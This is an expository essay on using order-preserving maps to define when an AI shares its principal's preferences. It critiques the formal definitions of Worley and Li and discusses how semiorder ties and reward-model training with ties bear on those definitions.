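# Order-preserving maps as a definition of an AI sharing a principal's preferences

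## Preference relations and the maps that preserve them

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. A common way to state this aim is that an AI should share the preferences of the person it works for. One way to make that precise is to compare how the person and the AI rank the same options. The AI shares the person's preferences if it prefers one option to another whenever the person does. In mathematical terms, the map from the person's ranking to the AI's must preserve order.

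The principal, written H for "human", is the person whose preferences count, and the AI, written A, is the system meant to share them. The idea of sharing preferences has several versions that are not equivalent. They differ over whether the AI must copy ties, whether it may rank options that the principal cannot compare, and whether it must match how much better one option is than another. They also differ over whether the options are sure outcomes, gambles over outcomes, or whole policies, which are rules for what the AI does in each situation. Order theory, the branch of mathematics that studies rankings, has exact terms for most of these differences, and economists use the same terms to describe what people want.

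### Ranking a set of options

Suppose a principal asks an AI to book a journey. The four possible outcomes are a direct train, a train with one change, a coach (a long-distance bus), and no trip. The principal likes the direct train best, finds the train with a change and the coach equally good, and prefers any of the three to no trip.

Economists usually build such a ranking out of a single relation, weak preference. The formula x ≽ y means that x is at least as good as y for the agent in question, and a subscript shows whose preference it is, as in x ≽_H y. Strict preference, x ≻ y, means that x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. Indifference, or a tie, x ~ y, means that both hold. The direct train is at least as good as the train with a change, and not the other way round, so the principal strictly prefers it. The train with a change and the coach are each at least as good as the other, so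 they tie. In one line, the principal's ranking is

direct ≻ change ~ coach ≻ no trip.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe a preference relation as the answers to a questionnaire. For each pair of options x and y, the possible answers are "I prefer x", "I prefer y", and "I regard them as equally desirable". Four options make six pairs, and the principal gives five strict preferences and one tie. The principal cannot answer "much better", because the relation records only order, not intensity.

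People sometimes cannot say which of two options they prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. When neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x holds, the options are incomparable and the relation has a gap. A relation without gaps is complete. A gap differs from a tie, because an indifferent person has compared the options and found them equal. Some gaps come only from lack of knowledge or reflection, and more thought would close them in exactly one way. Others could close in several ways, and some may not close at all because the person has no common measure for the options' merits.

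Transitivity requires that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. If the direct train is at least as good as the coach, and the coach is at least as good as no trip, then the direct train must be at least as good as no trip. People often violate this requirement. Osborne and Rubinstein posted 36 questions online, each comparing two of nine vacation packages. Of roughly 1,300 responses by April 2018, only 15% were fully transitive, and the median respondent was inconsistent on six of the 84 possible triples. A quarter of respondents were inconsistent on one triple in which two of the three packages were the same weekend in Paris with its features listed in a different order.

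The best-known argument that such patterns are mistakes is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. She starts with A, pays to get C, pays to get B, and pays to get A back, so she ends up with the same stamp and thirty cents less. The argument relies on the controversial assumption that a preferred swap is always worth some payment. Order theory builds transitivity into its basic object, the preorder, which is any transitive relation in which every option is at least as good as itself. A preorder can have both ties and gaps. The principal's ranking of journeys is a complete ranking, which is a preorder that may have ties but has no gaps.

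An AI can have a preference relation in this sense whether or not it has anything like a mind. Osborne and Rubinstein treat preferences as a description of a person's mental attitude, but the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define them by choices alone. One could infer an AI's ranking from its choices between pairs of options or from the scores it assigns to options, and the order theory is the same in both cases.

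### Maps between rankings

A map assigns to each element of one set exactly one element of another. Suppose the options are a train and a bus, with train ≻ bus, and the ratings are one, two or three stars, where more stars are better. There are nine maps from the options to the ratings.

A monotone map f preserves every weak preference, so f(x) ≽ f(y) in the second set whenever x ≽ y in the first. In *Seven Sketches in Compositionality*, Fong and Spivak (2018) treat monotone maps as the right kind of structure-preserving map between preorders. If someone prefers the train to the bus, and a map gives each of them one to three stars, then giving the train three stars and the bus one is monotone. Giving both three stars is also monotone, because the train's rating is still at least as high as the bus's. Giving the train one star and the bus three is not. Six of the nine possible maps are monotone.

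An order embedding also requires the converse, so x ≽ y if and only if f(x) ≽ f(y). Giving each option three stars is order-preserving but not an embedding, because the bus's rating is at least as high as the train's even though the bus is not at least as good as the train. Only the three maps that give the train more stars than the bus are embeddings.

An order isomorphism is a monotone map with a monotone inverse. It pairs the elements of the two orders one to one and preserves the order in both directions. In effect, as Fong and Spivak put it, it only relabels the elements. A map from two options to three ratings can't be an isomorphism, because at least one rating has no partner. If the scale has only thumbs up and thumbs down, sending the train to thumbs up and the bus to thumbs down is an isomorphism.

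Monotone maps can be very uninformative. A map that sends every option to the same element is monotone whatever the ranking. If no two different options in the first set are comparable, every map from that set is monotone, because there is no order to preserve.

### Utility functions

Economists often represent a ranking with a utility function, which gives better options higher numbers. A function u does this if x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), which makes it an order embedding into the real numbers. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Utility theory* describes the subject as dealing with ordered sets and their monotone mappings into numbers.

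Such numbers always exist for a finite complete ranking. Osborne and Rubinstein find them by assigning 1 to the worst option, or to all the options tied for worst, then 2 to the worst of the remaining options, and so on until every option has a number. In the journey example, this gives 1 to no trip, 2 to both the train with a change and the coach, and 3 to the direct train.

Many other numbers would serve as well. Osborne and Rubinstein assign the utilities 5, −1, −1 and −17 in an example with the same structure, one option on top, two tied in the middle and one at the bottom. If u represents a complete ranking, so does any strictly increasing relabeling of its values, meaning one that always sends a larger number to a larger number. Conversely, according to lecture slides from Columbia University, if two utility functions represent the same choices, some strictly increasing function turns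 one into the other. With 3, 2 and 1, the step from no trip to the coach equals the step from the coach to the direct train; with 5, −1 and −17, it is nearly three times as large. Both sets of numbers represent the principal's ranking equally well, so the sizes of the differences carry no information here. Attaching meaning to them takes further information, usually about how the principal ranks gambles.

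A complete ranking of infinitely many options may have no utility function. One example is the ranking of a traveler who cares first about comfort and considers cheapness only to break ties, where both can take any value from 0 to 1. At each comfort level the traveler prefers the cheapest journey to the most expensive, so a utility function would have to leave an interval of numbers between the two. Intervals for different comfort levels could not overlap, and each would contain a fraction. There would then be at least as many fractions as comfort levels, which Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mistakenly extends this failure to finite sets, citing the economist Gérard Debreu. Debreu's example has infinitely many options, and the recipe above works for every finite set.

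Gaps in the preference relation are a more serious obstacle, because a utility function makes any two options comparable. Suppose a principal counts one journey as at least as good as another only if it is at least as quick and at least as cheap. A two-hour flight for $150 and a nine-hour coach for $20 are then incomparable. We could still score journeys by adding the price in dollars to ten times the hours and treating lower totals as better. This score agrees with all her strict preferences, but it also puts the coach (110) ahead of the flight (170), a pair she does not rank. Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2021), in *Representing preorders with injective monotones*, call such a function a strict monotone. Recording the gaps as well takes more than one function. With one function for speed and another for cheapness, x ≽ y holds exactly when both functions rate x at least as high as y. Every preorder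 has a representation of this form, called a multi-utility, if the family of functions can be large enough.

### Four conditions on the AI's ranking

Now put the principal's ranking on one side and the AI's on the other. The simplest case is the one where both rank the same options, so that the map sends each option to itself and only the order can differ. (If the AI describes the world in other terms than the principal does, someone must first say which of its options corresponds to which of hers.) Four conditions on the pair of rankings are then available:

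- Weak preservation: if x ≽_H y, then x ≽_A y. The map is monotone.
- Strict preservation: if x ≻_H y, then x ≻_A y.
- No reversal: there is no pair with x ≻_H y and y ≻_A x.
- Order embedding: x ≽_H y if and only if x ≽_A y.

When both rankings cover the same options, an order embedding is also an isomorphism, and the two rankings are identical. Here is how five possible AI rankings of the journeys compare with a principal's ranking of direct ≻ change ~ coach ≻ no trip.

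| The AI's ranking | Weak preservation | Strict preservation | No reversal | Order embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct ~ change ~ coach ≻ no trip | yes | no | yes | no |
| direct ≻ coach ≻ change ≻ no trip | no | yes | yes | no |
| direct ~ change ≻ coach ≻ no trip | no | no | yes | no |
| direct ≻ change ~ coach ≻ no trip | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| change ~ coach ≻ direct ≻ no trip | no | no | no | no |

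An AI with the ranking in the first row keeps the principal's tie and adds two more, between the direct train and each of the other journeys. Weak preservation permits this because the direct train is still at least as good as the others. An AI that puts the coach above the train with a change keeps all five of the principal's strict preferences but breaks her tie. It fails weak preservation on one comparison, because the principal considers the train with a change at least as good as the coach and the AI does not. The ranking in the third row loses one strict preference and breaks the tie, but it never puts an option strictly above one that the principal prefers. The ranking in the last row does, because it puts the coach above the direct train.

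There are 75 complete rankings of four options, counting those with ties. Twelve of them contain no reversal of the principal's ranking, four satisfy weak preservation, three satisfy strict preservation, and one is an order embedding.

An order embedding satisfies the other three conditions. Weak and strict preservation each exclude reversals, because if x ≻_H y, either one gives x ≽_A y, which is incompatible with y ≻_A x. Neither weak nor strict preservation implies the other, as the first two rows of the table show. When the principal's ranking is complete, the two together are equivalent to an order embedding. If x ≽_A y but not x ≽_H y, then completeness gives y ≻_H x, and strict preservation gives y ≻_A x, which contradicts x ≽_A y.

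That last step fails if the principal's relation has a gap. For example, a principal may be unable to compare a night train with an early flight, while the AI strictly prefers the flight. Weak preservation, strict preservation and no reversal all hold, because the principal has no preference between the two for the AI to lose or reverse. Order embedding does not hold, because it requires the AI to have a gap there too.

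The names of these conditions vary between fields, and the meaning of "order-preserving" varies the most. Fong and Spivak use it for the one-way condition, called weak preservation here. Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial representations of orderings*, use it for the two-way condition when they discuss complete rankings, and elsewhere in the paper for functions that keep strict preferences strict. They call a map into the real numbers that satisfies both weak and strict preservation a Richter–Peleg utility representation, which Hack and colleagues treat as another name for their strict monotone. In the journey example, an "order-preserving" AI could have any of four complete rankings in Fong and Spivak's sense, but only one in the two-way sense.

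## The view that the AI's ranking should follow from the principal's

In his 2018 essay *Formally Stating the AI Alignment Problem*, G Gordon Worley III proposed a definition in which the principal's ranking limits the AI's, but not the reverse. He wanted the definition to hold for any AI, however engineers built it. Worley's H stands for humanity, which he treats as a single agent, but the argument is the same for one person.

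### From equal utilities to a one-way condition

Worley rejects the requirement that the AI have the same utility function as the principal, U_A = U_H, for two reasons. People's preferences may be too inconsistent for U_H to exist. An AI will also probably have preferences about matters people are indifferent to, such as how its own code is arranged after it modifies itself, when the arrangement doesn't affect its behavior. A simpler objection is that many utility functions represent the same ranking, so a principal and an AI could agree on every comparison and still have different utility functions.

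Worley then considers requiring the AI to value every option at least as much as the principal does, so that U_A(x) ≥ U_H(x) for all x. He objects that this compares numbers belonging to two different agents, when an agent's utilities only have to fit with each other. He also sees trouble if the two scales happen to be comparable. Suppose

U_A(x) = 4, U_A(y) = 3, U_H(x) = 2, U_H(y) = 1.

The order-preserving condition can hold, with both agents preferring x to y, even when the AI values y more than the principal values x (U_A(y) > U_H(x)). Worley would rather avoid this inversion when, for example, x is killing one person and y is killing ten, because it might have bad results when someone reasons about the two agents' joint utility.

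The example is weaker than it looks because adding the two functions gives x a total of 6 and y a total of 4, so the combined ranking still puts x first. Swapping the AI's two numbers, so that U_A(x) = 3 and U_A(y) = 4, makes a better counterexample. The AI still values each option more than the principal does, but it would now rather kill ten people than one. If the set of options is finite, adding a large enough constant to any AI's utilities makes that AI meet the condition without changing its preferences.

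Worley therefore turns to the order of the options within each agent's ranking. He first describes what he wants in words. The AI should prefer x to y if the principal does. If the principal has no preference between them, the AI may prefer either. The AI must not prefer x to y if the principal prefers y to x. He then gives a formula that he takes to mean precisely this, Statement 1. An AI is aligned with H over a set of choices X if, for all x and y in X,

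U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

Statement 2 removes the utility functions. Worley thinks that people are too inconsistent, and AIs too short of computing power, to have the complete and transitive preferences that a utility function requires. (He also lists antisymmetry, which would forbid ties between different options, but a utility function can give two options the same number.) He keeps only a weak preference relation for each agent and requires that

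x ≼_H y implies x ≼_A y,

where x ≼ y means the same as y ≽ x. This is weak preservation with the worse option written first. Worley goes on to three further statements, because the AI and the principal may not understand the options in the same way.

### What the condition does without

Statement 1 never directly compares one of the AI's numbers with one of the principal's. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in one of the models in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, where people and an AI agent each give every state of the world a value from 0 to 1. The comparison requires an extra assumption that both use the same scale, on which 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 the best. Training then guarantees that the agent's values differ from the human ones in at most a given share of states.

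Cross and colleagues give the example of a railroad junction with two trains and two switches. People give 0.9 to the state in which both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two states in which one train turns, and 0 to the state in which both turn and crash. An agent that agrees with people on the other three states but gives the crash a 1 would cause the crash if it had enough power. Cross and colleagues call an agent catastrophic if human value falls to its minimum however the agent optimizes. They prove that when people consider no state perfect, their guarantee excludes every catastrophic agent only if it requires the agent's values to equal the human ones exactly.

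Statement 1 excludes all such agents without needing a shared scale, because it requires the state people like best to be among those the agent likes best. It also allows an agent whose value for each state is half the human value. That agent ranks the four states exactly as people do, although it assigns different values to three of them.

Statement 2 needs only comparisons, not utility functions. The model in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) also starts from comparisons, and assumes that people can judge qualitatively which of two things fits a value better. Unlike Statement 2, it supposes that an unknown numerical function lies behind those judgments. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, makes the deeper objection that utility functions run into difficulty when an AI must pursue several independent objectives that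 nobody can reduce to one another. He counts preference orderings among their equivalents, so replacing the numbers with a complete ranking would not satisfy him. Statement 2 goes further by allowing the principal to leave some pairs unranked, and the AI may rank those pairs either way.

The condition also works for a principal whose preferences form a cycle, like the stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. An AI with transitive preferences can satisfy Statement 2 only by being indifferent among the three stamps. If it had to share each of her strict preferences, no transitive AI would qualify. This is an advantage of the weaker condition, since most of the people in Osborne and Rubinstein's vacation survey gave answers that were not fully transitive. The drawback is that the AI has no preference among exactly the options on which the principal's preferences conflict.

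### The formula and the description disagree

Worley's formula does not mean what his description says. The description amounts to strict preservation, which already rules out reversals, while the formula is weak preservation. For the principal with the ranking direct ≻ change ~ coach ≻ no trip, these are all the complete rankings that satisfy at least one of the two:

| The AI's ranking | Worley's formula | Worley's description |
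|---|---|---|
| direct ≻ change ~ coach ≻ no trip | yes | yes |
| direct ~ change ~ coach ≻ no trip | yes | no |
| direct ≻ change ~ coach ~ no trip | yes | no |
| direct ~ change ~ coach ~ no trip | yes | no |
| direct ≻ coach ≻ change ≻ no trip | no | yes |
| direct ≻ change ≻ coach ≻ no trip | no | yes |

The AI in the fourth row is indifferent to everything, so it gives every journey the same utility, say 0. Then U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y) is 0 ≤ 0 for every pair, and the implication holds whatever the principal prefers. By Statement 1, this AI is aligned with the principal, and equally aligned with someone who would most like to stay at home. If it chooses at random, the principal gets the direct train a quarter of the time and no trip just as often.

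The formula in Statement 1 also excludes AIs that Worley wanted to allow. Suppose an AI prefers the coach to the train with a change because the coach company's booking page is easier for it to use, while the principal gives both journeys a utility of 2. Applying the formula to the pair in both orders requires the AI to give them equal utilities too, so this AI fails, even though it would book the direct train whenever there was one. The formula also excludes an AI that prefers one arrangement of its code to another when people are indifferent between them. Worley rejected U_A = U_H partly because it ruled out such preferences.

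The trouble is the direction in which the formula treats strict preferences. An implication is equivalent to its contrapositive, which here is

U_A(x) > U_A(y) implies U_H(x) > U_H(y).

So the formula requires the principal to share each of the AI's strict preferences, while the description requires the AI to share each of the principal's. An AI indifferent to everything has no strict preferences for the principal to share, so it satisfies the formula automatically. Replacing both ≤ signs in Statement 1 with < would give the condition Worley described.

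Under the formula, the AI's favorite options include all of the principal's favorites, but may also include options the principal ranks lower. Under the description, if both rankings are complete, each of the AI's favorites is also one of the principal's. So a principal who lets the AI pick any one of its favorites can count on a good result only under the description.

One could defend Worley by reading "no preference" as a gap in the ranking rather than a tie. This does not help Statement 1, because utility functions leave no gaps. It does reconcile Statement 2 with the freedom Worley wanted to give the AI, but an AI indifferent to everything also satisfies Statement 2.

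A condition that runs from the AI's preferences to the principal's can be reasonable if the principal first learns what the AI knows. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if learning the beliefs and utilities that drive its choices would lead her to agree with its preferences over acts. Suppose an AI knows that engineering work has closed the direct train line, and the principal does not. The AI prefers booking the coach to booking the direct train, and she prefers the opposite. The AI therefore fails both Worley's formula and his description, yet she would agree with it as soon as she heard about the closure. They rank the journeys themselves identically throughout and differ only over acts whose results are uncertain.

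The mismatch between formula and description matters more because Worley, in his series of posts *Formal Alignment*, wanted a definition precise enough that mathematics could show whether a proposed alignment method would work. Anyone checking methods against Statement 1 would have to approve one that reliably produced indifferent AIs.

Worley reported that the main objection in early replies to the essay was to his assumption that any AI worth aligning would be conscious. He first makes that assumption in Statement 3, so the objection does not apply to the first two statements. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) quotes the definition, in terms of both utilities and preference orderings, among several dozen proposals from the literature. He does not test it, and he defines the control problem in ordinary language as the question of how humanity can stay safely in control.

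The field did not settle on Worley's version. In December 2018, Carroll's *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* found no single accepted definition of alignment. The researcher Paul Christiano had proposed a simple one that had gained some support, under which an AI is aligned with H if it is trying to do what H wants. An AI indifferent to everything would presumably fail that test, since it is not trying to do anything. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) again defines alignment in terms of rankings, but makes it a matter of degree, measured by how much two agents' rankings of outcomes overlap.

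### A one-way condition in Lean

In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) wrote a similar condition in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Li's main subject is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theorem about preferences over lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. If an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

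Two of the axioms are completeness and transitivity. Independence requires that if the agent prefers lottery p to lottery q, it also prefers a mixture of p and a third lottery to a mixture of q and that third lottery in the same proportion. Continuity requires that if the agent ranks q between p and r, it prefers some mixture of p and r to q, and prefers q to some other mixture of p and r.

Li's definition of an aligned AI imposes all four axioms on the AI and none on people, whose preferences can be any relation between lotteries. Li links the two with a "deference principle". As Li explains it, if people prefer p to r whenever they prefer q to r, for every lottery r, then the AI should prefer p to q. When people's preferences form a preorder, this is equivalent to Statement 2. When their preferences are cyclic, it is a weaker requirement. The stamp collector prefers B to C but does not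 prefer A to C, so her preference for A over B does not constrain the AI, and neither do her other two preferences. The AI may rank the three stamps in any order, whereas Statement 2 would force a tie. This seems a sensible way to pick out what Li calls "clear human preferences" in the code.

The printed code, however, reverses the condition. Its premise is that people prefer q to r whenever they prefer p to r, but its conclusion is still that the AI prefers p to q. If people's preferences form a preorder, the AI must then rank p at least as high as q whenever people rank q at least as high as p. An AI that reversed the principal's ranking, putting no trip first and the direct train last, would satisfy this condition, while an AI that shared the ranking would not. The code would match the explanation if the human relation listed the worse option first, but Li reads it with the better option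 first. Lean can check whether a proof follows from a definition, but not whether the definition expresses what its author meant.

Li also includes a safety clause. If a lottery p carries any chance of catastrophe, the AI must prefer another lottery q to p. In the code, though, q only has to be at least as good as p in the AI's ranking, and q can be p itself, so every AI meets the clause.

An AI that is indifferent among all lotteries satisfies the whole definition, under either direction of the deference principle, because its utility function is constant and the axioms about strict preferences never apply to it. As printed, the definition admits no other AI, because of a slip in the continuity axiom. Li states the axiom for any p ≽ q ≽ r with p ≻ r, which allows q to be p itself. Suppose an AI strictly prefers the direct train to no trip, and let p and q both be the direct train for certain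 and r be no trip. The axiom then requires some gamble between the direct train and no trip that the AI strictly prefers to a guaranteed direct train, but independence rules this out. The same contradiction arises for any strict preference. The usual form of the axiom, which applies only when p ≻ q ≻ r, removes the contradiction and admits AIs with strict preferences, but the indifferent AI still qualifies.

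## What to require of ties and strict preferences

A complete ranking sorts the options into tiers, with ties inside each tier and strict preferences between tiers. The principal's journeys form three tiers, and the middle one contains both the coach and the train with a change. If the AI's ranking is also complete, the four conditions differ in which changes to those tiers they allow the AI to make.

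Under weak preservation, the AI must keep each of the principal's ties but may turn her strict preferences into ties, so it can merge neighboring tiers but not split one. With three tiers, the AI can keep or erase each of the two boundaries, so four rankings satisfy weak preservation.

Strict preservation requires the AI to keep both boundaries between tiers, but it allows any order within a tier. Only the middle tier has more than one option, and its two options can be ranked in three ways (either one first, or tied), so three rankings qualify. An AI that satisfies both conditions can neither merge nor split tiers, so its ranking is the same as the principal's.

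The no-reversal condition allows a ranking to merge tiers and split ties at once, as long as no option ends up above one from a higher tier. Six of the twelve rankings it permits satisfy neither weak nor strict preservation, including direct ~ change ≻ coach ≻ no trip.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls preference relations without reversals "conflict free" and combines them by ranking x above y if at least one of the relations does, and treating the two as tied if none ranks either above the other. If u_H and u_A are utility functions for the principal and the AI, then u_H + u_A represents the combined ranking, because whenever one of them favors x over y, the other does not favor y. So there are no reversals exactly when a single ranking can respect every strict preference on both sides.

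When one AI hands work to another, the condition can hold at each step but fail overall. Suppose the principal prefers the direct train to no trip, her AI is indifferent between them, and the second AI prefers no trip. Neither AI reverses a preference of the agent before it, but the second AI reverses the principal's. Weak and strict preservation don't have this problem. If each agent in a chain weakly preserves the preferences of the agent before it, the last agent weakly preserves the principal's, and the same is true of strict preservation.

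### What the AI picks from a menu

An option on a finite menu is best for an agent if the agent ranks it at least as high as every other option on the menu. A complete ranking always has at least one best option and may have several. The two facts about best options that separated Worley's formula from his description hold on every such menu, and both have short proofs.

Strict preservation guarantees that every option best for the AI is also best for the principal. Suppose x is best for the AI but not for the principal. Then the menu contains some y with y ≻_H x. Strict preservation gives y ≻_A x, which contradicts x being best for the AI.

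Weak preservation gives the opposite inclusion. If x ≽_H y for every y on the menu, then x ≽_A y for every such y, so each of the principal's best options is also one of the AI's.

Under no reversal, one of the two sets of best options always contains the other, so they always overlap. If neither contained the other, some x would be best only for the principal and some y would be best only for the AI. Then x ≻_H y and y ≻_A x, which is a reversal. Which set contains the other can change from menu to menu, as the last row of this table shows.

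| The AI's ranking | Conditions it satisfies | Best for the AI, all four journeys | Best for the AI, direct train sold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct ≻ change ~ coach ≻ no trip | all four | direct | change, coach |
| direct ≻ coach ≻ change ≻ no trip | strict preservation, no reversal | direct | coach |
| direct ~ change ~ coach ≻ no trip | weak preservation, no reversal | direct, change, coach | change, coach |
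| direct ~ change ≻ coach ≻ no trip | no reversal | direct, change | change |

The first row is the principal's own ranking, so it shows what is best for her. If an AI has the ranking in the third row and chooses at random among its best options, it books her favorite only a third of the time. The AI in the last row may book a worse train than she wanted while the direct one is available, but it always chooses well once the direct train has sold out.

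The converses of these guarantees also hold. Suppose that on every two-option menu, every option that is best for the AI is also best for the principal. If x ≻_H y, then x is her only best option on the menu of x and y, so it must be the AI's only best option too, and strict preservation holds. A similar argument works for the other conditions. A principal can therefore choose between the conditions by deciding what she wants from the AI's picks.

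If the AI draws up a shortlist and leaves the decision to the principal, weak preservation ensures that the shortlist includes all her best options, although it might include every other option too. If the AI acts without asking, she needs strict preservation. An AI that satisfies only weak preservation could still serve her well by consulting her whenever it ranks options as tied.

### Whether the AI should copy ties

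The main argument for letting the AI break ties is that it often has to choose even when the principal is indifferent. If the direct train has sold out and she is indifferent between the other train and the coach, the AI must still book one of them. By her own ranking, she loses nothing if it books the one it prefers. Strict preservation also keeps the AI's preferences subordinate to hers. It can choose the coach because it likes the company's booking page only if she has no preference, however slight, for the train. Worley meant to let the AI break ties this way, but his formula doesn't allow it.

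However, an AI with preferences of its own will break ties the same way every time. If a thousand travelers are indifferent between the train and the coach, an AI that breaks ties at random sends about five hundred by each. An AI that prefers the coach sends all thousand by coach. No traveler is worse off by her own ranking, but the train company loses about five hundred passengers, and the travelers' rankings don't take that into account. Consistent tie-breaking can also reduce variety in writing and advice, because an AI that slightly prefers one of several equally good answers may give everyone the same one.

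These objections concern other people, or the effect of many choices together. They are reasons to restrict how an AI breaks ties, for example by making it choose at random, but they don't show that the principal herself gains if the AI is indifferent whenever she is. And the AI should not copy one common kind of tie.

### Ties that hide a small preference

People may report a tie because the difference between two options is too small for them to notice. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) develops a theory of preference for such cases, in which indifference need not be transitive. In Luce's example, which *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) reproduces, someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Cups numbered 0 to 400 contain increasing amounts of sugar, from one cube in cup 0 to five in cup 400,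 in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next, but prefers cup 0 to cup 400.

Luce called a relation of this kind a semiorder. The drinker has a utility function u, but strictly prefers x to y only if the difference exceeds a threshold δ:

x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ.

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that strict preferences over a finite set have this form exactly when they meet three requirements, which Suzuki lists:

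- No option is strictly preferred to itself.
- If w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x.
- If w ≻ x and x ≻ y, then any further option z has w ≻ z or z ≻ y.

The last requirement makes sense because w is then more than two thresholds above y, so no z can be within one threshold of both.

Suppose the drinker notices a difference only if it is more than half a cube. She then strictly prefers cup 0 to cup 51 and every later cup, and reports a tie between cup 0 and each of cups 1 to 50. Weak preservation requires an AI to tie cup 0 with cup 1, cup 1 with cup 2, and so on. If the AI's ranking is transitive, it must be indifferent among all 401 cups and would serve her five cubes as readily as one, so no complete ranking can match all her judgments.

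Strict preservation is easy to satisfy here. An AI that ranks the cups from least sugar to most shares all her strict preferences. So does one that uses only eight tiers (cups 0 to 50, cups 51 to 101, and so on). Every such AI has to break at least one of her ties between neighboring cups, because it must rank cup 0 above cup 400. The eight-tier AI, for example, prefers cup 50 to cup 51, which she cannot tell apart.

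This protects her against a gradual decline. If the AI may swap her cup for the next one whenever it ranks the new cup at least as high, an AI that copied each of her reported ties would make all 400 swaps and leave her with five cubes. An AI with a complete ranking that satisfies strict preservation may also make many swaps, but it ranks the final cup at least as high as the first, so she cannot strictly prefer the first and ends up with at most half a cube more than she had.

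Strict preservation leaves open which way the AI breaks her ties within that half cube, but the AI can work out her order from her other answers. She reports a tie between cups 0 and 1, but she strictly prefers cup 0 to cup 51 and does not strictly prefer cup 1 to cup 51. In Luce's model this can happen only if u(0) > u(1). Comparisons with a third cup settle the order of every neighboring pair in the same way, so an AI could recover her full ranking of the 401 cups even though each of her judgments has a threshold of half a cube. It could then break ties in her favor instead of its own. Real people would have to answer many questions, and their answers near the threshold would vary from day to day, which Luce's model leaves out because its threshold is sharp.

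Unnoticeable differences can lead to a cycle of strict preferences when they come with a payment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the philosopher Warren Quinn's case of a "self-torturer", who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1000. Each week he can turn it up by one, which makes the pain negligibly worse, and receive $10,000. He prefers each step to staying put, but may eventually reach settings so painful that he would give up the whole fortune to return to 0. His strict preferences then form a cycle, like the stamp collector's, so no AI with a complete ranking can share all of them. On a finite set, such an AI exists exactly when the principal's strict preferences contain no cycle, as is true of the coffee drinker. The encyclopedia states this result in terms of thresholds that may differ from pair to pair.

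### How reward learning treats ties

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label saying which response is better. The standard way to turn scores into predictions about those labels is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x) is the score of response x, the model gives the probability that a judge prefers x to y as

P(x ≻ y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)).

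If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. A reward model that gives every response the same score does no better than a coin toss on any pair. Training therefore favors something close to strict preservation, and the indifferent AI does badly even though it satisfies weak preservation.

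The labels usually don't allow ties, so a judge who sees no difference must still pick a response. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from a dataset released by Anthropic. A user asks for help setting up an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. The dataset records the first as better. Ten reward models trained on the dataset scored it higher by an average of only 0.0027 points, far less than the standard deviation of 0.22.

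One remedy is to add ties as a third outcome. Liu and colleagues use a version of Bradley–Terry that Rao and Kupper published in 1967:

P(x ≻ y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + θe^r(y)), with θ ≥ 1.

The probability of a tie is what remains after subtracting the probabilities of the two possible wins from one. When θ = 1, there are no ties and the formula reduces to the original. When θ = 2 and the scores are equal, a win for x, a win for y and a tie each have probability one third. A judge is more likely than not to prefer x only if its score leads by more than log θ, so log θ corresponds to Luce's threshold in a model that allows for noise. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) compares this model with one Davidson proposed in 1970. The formulas differ, but both make ties most likely when the scores are close.

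Liu and colleagues prove that if judgments follow the Rao–Kupper model and judges who see a tie pick at random, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited data learns score differences that are too small. With θ = 2, it learns a true difference of 1 as about 0.90. The error never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/2θ), which is about 0.22 in this case. The learned difference always has the same sign as the true one, so the model orders the responses correctly and gets only the strength of preference wrong. With limited data the order is less reliable, because a single random label is indistinguishable from a real preference.

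In experiments, language models fine-tuned with the tie-aware method did better than those fine-tuned with the ordinary one. But other language models supplied the tie labels, because human datasets with ties were scarce. The result is encouraging for the method, but it is weaker evidence about ties in people's preferences.

A simpler remedy is to count a tie as half a win and half a loss. According to *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, this breaks the model's statistical assumptions but can work well if the only aim is to estimate each competitor's strength. In training, counting ties this way pushes the scores of the two tied options toward equality.

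Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, compared this treatment with leaving ties out. They trained world models, which predict what happens next in an environment, on comparisons between predicted moves in a maze, a sliding-tile puzzle and the box-pushing game Sokoban. With 10,000 labels, including ties had a small and inconsistent effect. On Sokoban it reduced the average error of their baseline method from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised that of their own method from 0.078 to 0.085, and most of the differences across the study fell within the confidence intervals. A program supplied the labels and declared a tie only when two predictions had exactly the same error, so no tie hid a small preference. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether it is safe to discard the ties that people report.

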